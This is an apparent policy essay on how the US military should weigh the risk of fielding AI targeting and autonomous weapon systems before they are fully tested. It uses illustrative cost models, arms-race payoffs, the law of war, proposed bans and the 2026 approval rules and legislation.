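The argument for early fielding is strongest where an enemy weapon is killing people now and mistakes show up quickly. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. A unit under drone attack may lose soldiers every week it waits for a better jammer. Once the jammer arrives, the unit finds out within seconds whether it works. A staff that uses a planning agent may follow poor advice for months without noticing, so it learns much less from early fielding.

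Hegseth is more cautious in his September 2026 counter-drone memo than in his January strategy. ExecutiveGov reports that he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, without presuming that delay is worse. Approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, so some testing is still required before approval.

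### One recogniser, four decisions

A rough calculation can show when waiting costs more than error. Suppose an army can field a new version of its vehicle recogniser today or test it for *T* more weeks. Let *B* be the lives the new version would save each week compared with the old one, and *q* the probability that it has a serious hidden fault. Let *s* be the chance that the extra testing would find such a fault, and *L* the lives the fault would cost before someone stopped it. Waiting is better if

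q × s × L > B × T.

In this invented example, the test takes eight weeks, the probability of a serious fault is 20 percent, and the test would find half of such faults. Waiting for the test therefore means losing 8*B* lives but avoiding an expected loss of *L*/10.

| Use of the recogniser | Lives saved per week (*B*) | Lives a fault would cost (*L*) | Cost of waiting | Loss avoided | Better choice |
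|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting video for analysts | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | Field now |
| Defending a base, with an officer approving each shot | 0.25 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Field now |
| Firing automatically near towns in a slow war | 0.25 | 100 | 2 | 10 | Wait |
| Firing automatically at an invading army | 5 | 100 | 40 | 10 | Field now |

The model is the same in every row. In the slow war, the army should wait if it puts the probability of a serious fault at 4 percent or higher. Against an invasion, it should wait only if it puts that probability above 80 percent.

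A shorter test may be better than either fielding the new version at once or testing it for eight weeks. Suppose two weeks of testing would find 40 percent of serious faults, and the other six weeks only another 10 percent. For the base, a two-week test would lose 0.5 lives and save 0.8 on average, so it is better than both alternatives. An army at peace can often avoid the choice by continuing to test the new version while keeping it ready for an emergency.

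The result is only as accurate as the estimates, and the people who want a system usually supply the estimate of its benefits. In the slow war, overstating the weekly benefit fivefold would make fielding the system now look as good as waiting. The estimates of *q* and *L* are uncertain for the same reasons that testing is hard. The calculation also counts soldiers and civilians alike, which the law of war does not, so it can help an army decide how long to test but not whether an attack is lawful.

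### When both sides hurry

The calculation treats the enemy's behaviour as fixed, but a rival may respond to haste by hurrying too. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that militaries competing for superiority adopt complex, opaque technologies they cannot fully control, and that accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage will follow. A country can therefore gain superiority without becoming more secure, and its rivals' accidents can harm it too.

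A simple model shows how competition can lead both sides to accept less control. Suppose a country expects accident losses of 2 units if it tests properly and 10 if it hurries. If only one country hurries, it gains a lead worth 12 units, and the other loses 12. The table shows the result for the country making the choice.

| | Rival tests | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country tests | −2 | −14 |
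| Country hurries | +2 | −10 |

The country does better by hurrying, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both hurry and each ends up at −10, although each could have had −2.

Whether a country does better by hurrying or testing depends on how much the lead is worth. If it is worth only 5 units, a country that hurries alone gets −5 and one that tests alone gets −7, so each country does better by testing, whatever the other does. A few weeks' lead in recognising camouflage may be worth far more than the same lead in office chatbots, but the January memorandum treats both as a race.

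Danzig wanted rivals to discuss and plan for accidents because they share the danger. The Straits Times notes that American and Chinese security experts have called for consensus on military AI. But if the two countries agreed to test their software for longer, neither could easily check that the other was doing so.

### Waiting for measurement tools

Kuntz accepts much of the case for urgency. She argues that China's missiles and aircraft have made it doubtful that American reinforcements would reach a distant war in time, and that a large sensor and firing network could help make up for this. But she concludes that the department should not use algorithms to identify targets in such a network until it has tools to measure and predict the algorithms' accuracy and robustness. A human supervisor would not remove the need for these tools, because the supervisor would face great complexity under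 extreme time pressure.

She would also keep generative AI, including language models, out of such uses for now because it makes random errors. Analysts who know the risk could still use it as an aid. Models have improved since she wrote in June 2025, but the eight that Jensen and colleagues tested in 2026 gave the same answer all five times to fewer than half of the escalation prompts.

Tools for assessing accuracy are largely attainable. Testers can measure error rates in each condition on recent images, and Kuntz notes that businesses already measure how far incoming data differ from the training data and determine when a model needs retraining. Robustness is harder to assess because no test can bound the error rate in a condition the enemy has yet to invent. A force that insisted on dependable predictions for such conditions would never get them. It could reasonably ask for a tool that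 shows which conditions the evidence covers, and then use the system only in those.

Kuntz suggests that selected senior commanders and the department's AI office each develop tools, and that the defence secretary choose the better set after a few years. By then suppliers will have replaced their models many times, so the tools will have to be procedures that testers can repeat on any version. But if war comes first, her position would leave commanders facing an invasion without the network.

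### Thresholds fixed in advance

A risk threshold is the highest level of risk a person or society will accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) trace the accepted thresholds for safety-critical systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. Governments have not agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and West want democratic deliberation about how much harm to human life is acceptable. The AI Now Institute, where both work, argues that talk of an AI arms race is helping justify military systems that fall short of the standards for nuclear technology.

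Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety in nuclear defence and aviation, also doubts that human approval makes up for poor accuracy. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she calls the distinction between decision aids and autonomous weapons superficial in practice because of automation bias. She cites an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted messages. A model confused a payment with a payload, which put people on a target list. Someone caught that mistake, so human review can work, but she expects it to fail when reviewers have too little time.

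Khlaaf wants more scrutiny of the accuracy of the information that the human decision-maker receives. Officials have made general statements about human control, but these concern who decides and do not directly address her point. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. A Pentagon official gave a similar assurance in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report.

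Her figures are too broad to settle the matter. She puts the baseline accuracy of these systems at 30 to 60 percent and says that fast targeting at that level is not really different from indiscriminate targeting. But accuracy depends on the task and conditions. A search tool that finds 60 percent of the relevant reports may help an analyst, while a recogniser that is 98 percent accurate may be too unreliable to aim a weapon.

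No feasible amount of testing could show that a learned component meets the one-in-a-billion failure standard for aircraft control software. Applying that standard everywhere would rule out useful systems whose mistakes do little harm. The permitted failure rate can instead fall as the possible harm grows, so that it is much lower for a system that fires near towns than for one that sorts video.

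Officials can set such thresholds before they see a test result or face an invasion, which makes the thresholds harder to relax under pressure. But a threshold chosen in peacetime might forbid a system that would save many lives in an emergency. A rule could allow exceptions if a named official signs for each one and it expires on a stated date. The White House's June 2026 memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness to include performance outside intended operating conditions, but it sets no numerical thresholds.

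### Judging the staff and the model together

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College argues that reliability is the wrong standard for some uses. He accepts it for recognising vehicles, because people can check the model's labels and retrain it when a label is wrong. He considers it unsuitable for predicting the enemy's intentions, because a plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning.

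For such uses, he would judge the staff and the software together by how well they fit their surroundings. In every decision cycle, commanders would assess whether the combined system presents the relevant facts clearly, produces plausible explanations and revises its conclusions when events contradict them.

He also draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Suppose one system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its operators catch 95 percent of the mistakes. Another is wrong 1 percent of the time, but its operators have relaxed and catch only 40 percent. Mistakes get past the operators in 0.5 percent of cases with the first system and 0.6 percent with the second, so the more reliable system gives the worse result. But a system that is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time lets fewer mistakes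 through than either, even if nobody checks it.

Fit is a sensible way to judge a planning staff, but a weak basis for approving a weapon. Commanders can assess how well a system adapts only after they have used it for some time, and only if they learn what went wrong. Pfaff compares trust in such a system to a predator's trust in its senses, which need only be good enough for it to survive. But a predator can miss some of its prey and still survive, while people whom a weapon attacks by mistake don't benefit if it later improves. Fit also depends on the particular staff and version of the system, so staff and system need time to readjust after an update.

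### What the law asks of an uncertain commander

The law of war does not require certainty. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, explains the rules in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate, and do everything feasible to verify their targets. They must make these judgments themselves rather than leave them to a machine, and must do so reasonably and in good faith, using the information they have or reasonably should have. A mistake that kills civilians is not automatically a violation.

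A commander who uses an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or where and when. Trumbull imagines one that searches for tanks to attack for 24 hours over 100 square miles. It might find a tank in an empty field or on a busy street, where an attack could cause far more civilian harm.

Trumbull then imagines a drone that recognises enemy armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy in tests but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He argues that a commander could greatly reduce the legal problem this error rate creates by flying the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. A smaller warhead would reduce the harm to people near a real target. If the drone would come across 20 buses by day but only one at night, its chance of attacking at least one would fall from 88 percent to 10 percent, and the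 bus at night would probably be empty.

These precautions work because testers discovered that the drone mistook buses for armoured vehicles. If an update made it mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles instead, flying at night would offer little protection. A commander who knew only the old test results might choose the same limits in good faith. Whether that was reasonable could depend on whether the force had a practical way to test the new version and chose not to, so up-to-date evidence is a legal concern as well as a technical one.

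### Limits and prohibitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new law to deal with this uncertainty. Trumbull notes that it has proposed limits on the "duration, geographic scope and scale of use" of autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has also called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. In October 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general jointly urged states to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted dozens of states interested in prohibiting systems that operate without meaningful human control.

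Part of the humanitarian case is that using force requires an understanding of context. In Kuntz's summary, an algorithm might learn the criteria for a legitimate target but fail to cope when the person in front of it is a child. A ban would also remove the need to estimate a weapon's failure rate, a problem that affects every other position.

Kuntz opposes the ban and would rely on the existing law of war. She argues that requiring a person to select each target would make a firing network much slower, and that the enemy could use the delay to move out of reach or attack first. She concedes that people have good reason to doubt whether armed forces would apply the existing law responsibly.

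A ban on unpredictable weapons would still require someone to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since a force could remove an approval step by changing the software. A ban confined to autonomous weapons would not cover systems whose recommendations an officer approves without checking them.

The proposed limits on time, area and scale are more practical, because a simple monitor can enforce most of them and a government could adopt them without first settling the argument about a ban.

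### Who approves systems in 2026

Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials are formally responsible for approving most autonomous weapons. A defence official told Breaking Defense (2023) that a working group prepares the documents, but the senior reviewers make the decision. Human Rights Watch criticised the directive for allowing waivers of some of these reviews.

The directive is department policy, not statute. As the January memorandum is worded, the monthly board that can waive non-statutory rules could therefore waive the reviews too. The board belongs to the undersecretary for research and engineering, and its purpose is to remove barriers to faster fielding.

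The June presidential memorandum does not name an official to approve new models. It makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but that clause concerns free speech, privacy, surveillance and ideological bias. The military chain of command is still responsible for mistaken strikes. The White House also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days (by October 3), for review by the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

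Hegseth's January memorandum requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", so suppliers can no longer use their own terms to limit lawful military uses. The government therefore has more responsibility for deciding which lawful uses are wise.

The department's targeting doctrine, revised in April without public disclosure, anticipates a smaller role for people. According to NDTV, it describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop is compatible with the doctrine because it describes current practice, but it does not commit the department to keeping that practice.

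Hegseth has also created new posts for expanding the use of these systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports on a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, and a four-star officer will lead the new Autonomous Warfare Command. People whose job is to supply autonomous systems know a great deal about the harm caused by delay, but they have a reason to underestimate how much damage errors can do.

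A better arrangement would divide the judgment. Commanders could estimate the consequences of delay, independent testers could estimate how likely a serious fault is, and elected officials could set how much harm they will tolerate in each kind of use. One named person would then make the decision and sign for it. Kuntz proposes that the defence secretary authorise sensitive uses in the rules of engagement before each operation. This would put a senior official on record, but the current secretary has already told the department that speed wins, so his approval would be a weak check unless the law also limited what he could approve.

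Congress is considering such a law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into statute, so the board could no longer waive it. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop these systems, and that the department record failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Otherwise the bill largely supports the department's plans and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would rely on the operational testing office to check that systems work against adaptive enemies, although this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

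The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and negotiations on a final text are still under way, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The Senate's rules may have another chance if negotiators drop them. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate text largely draws on, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January 2027.
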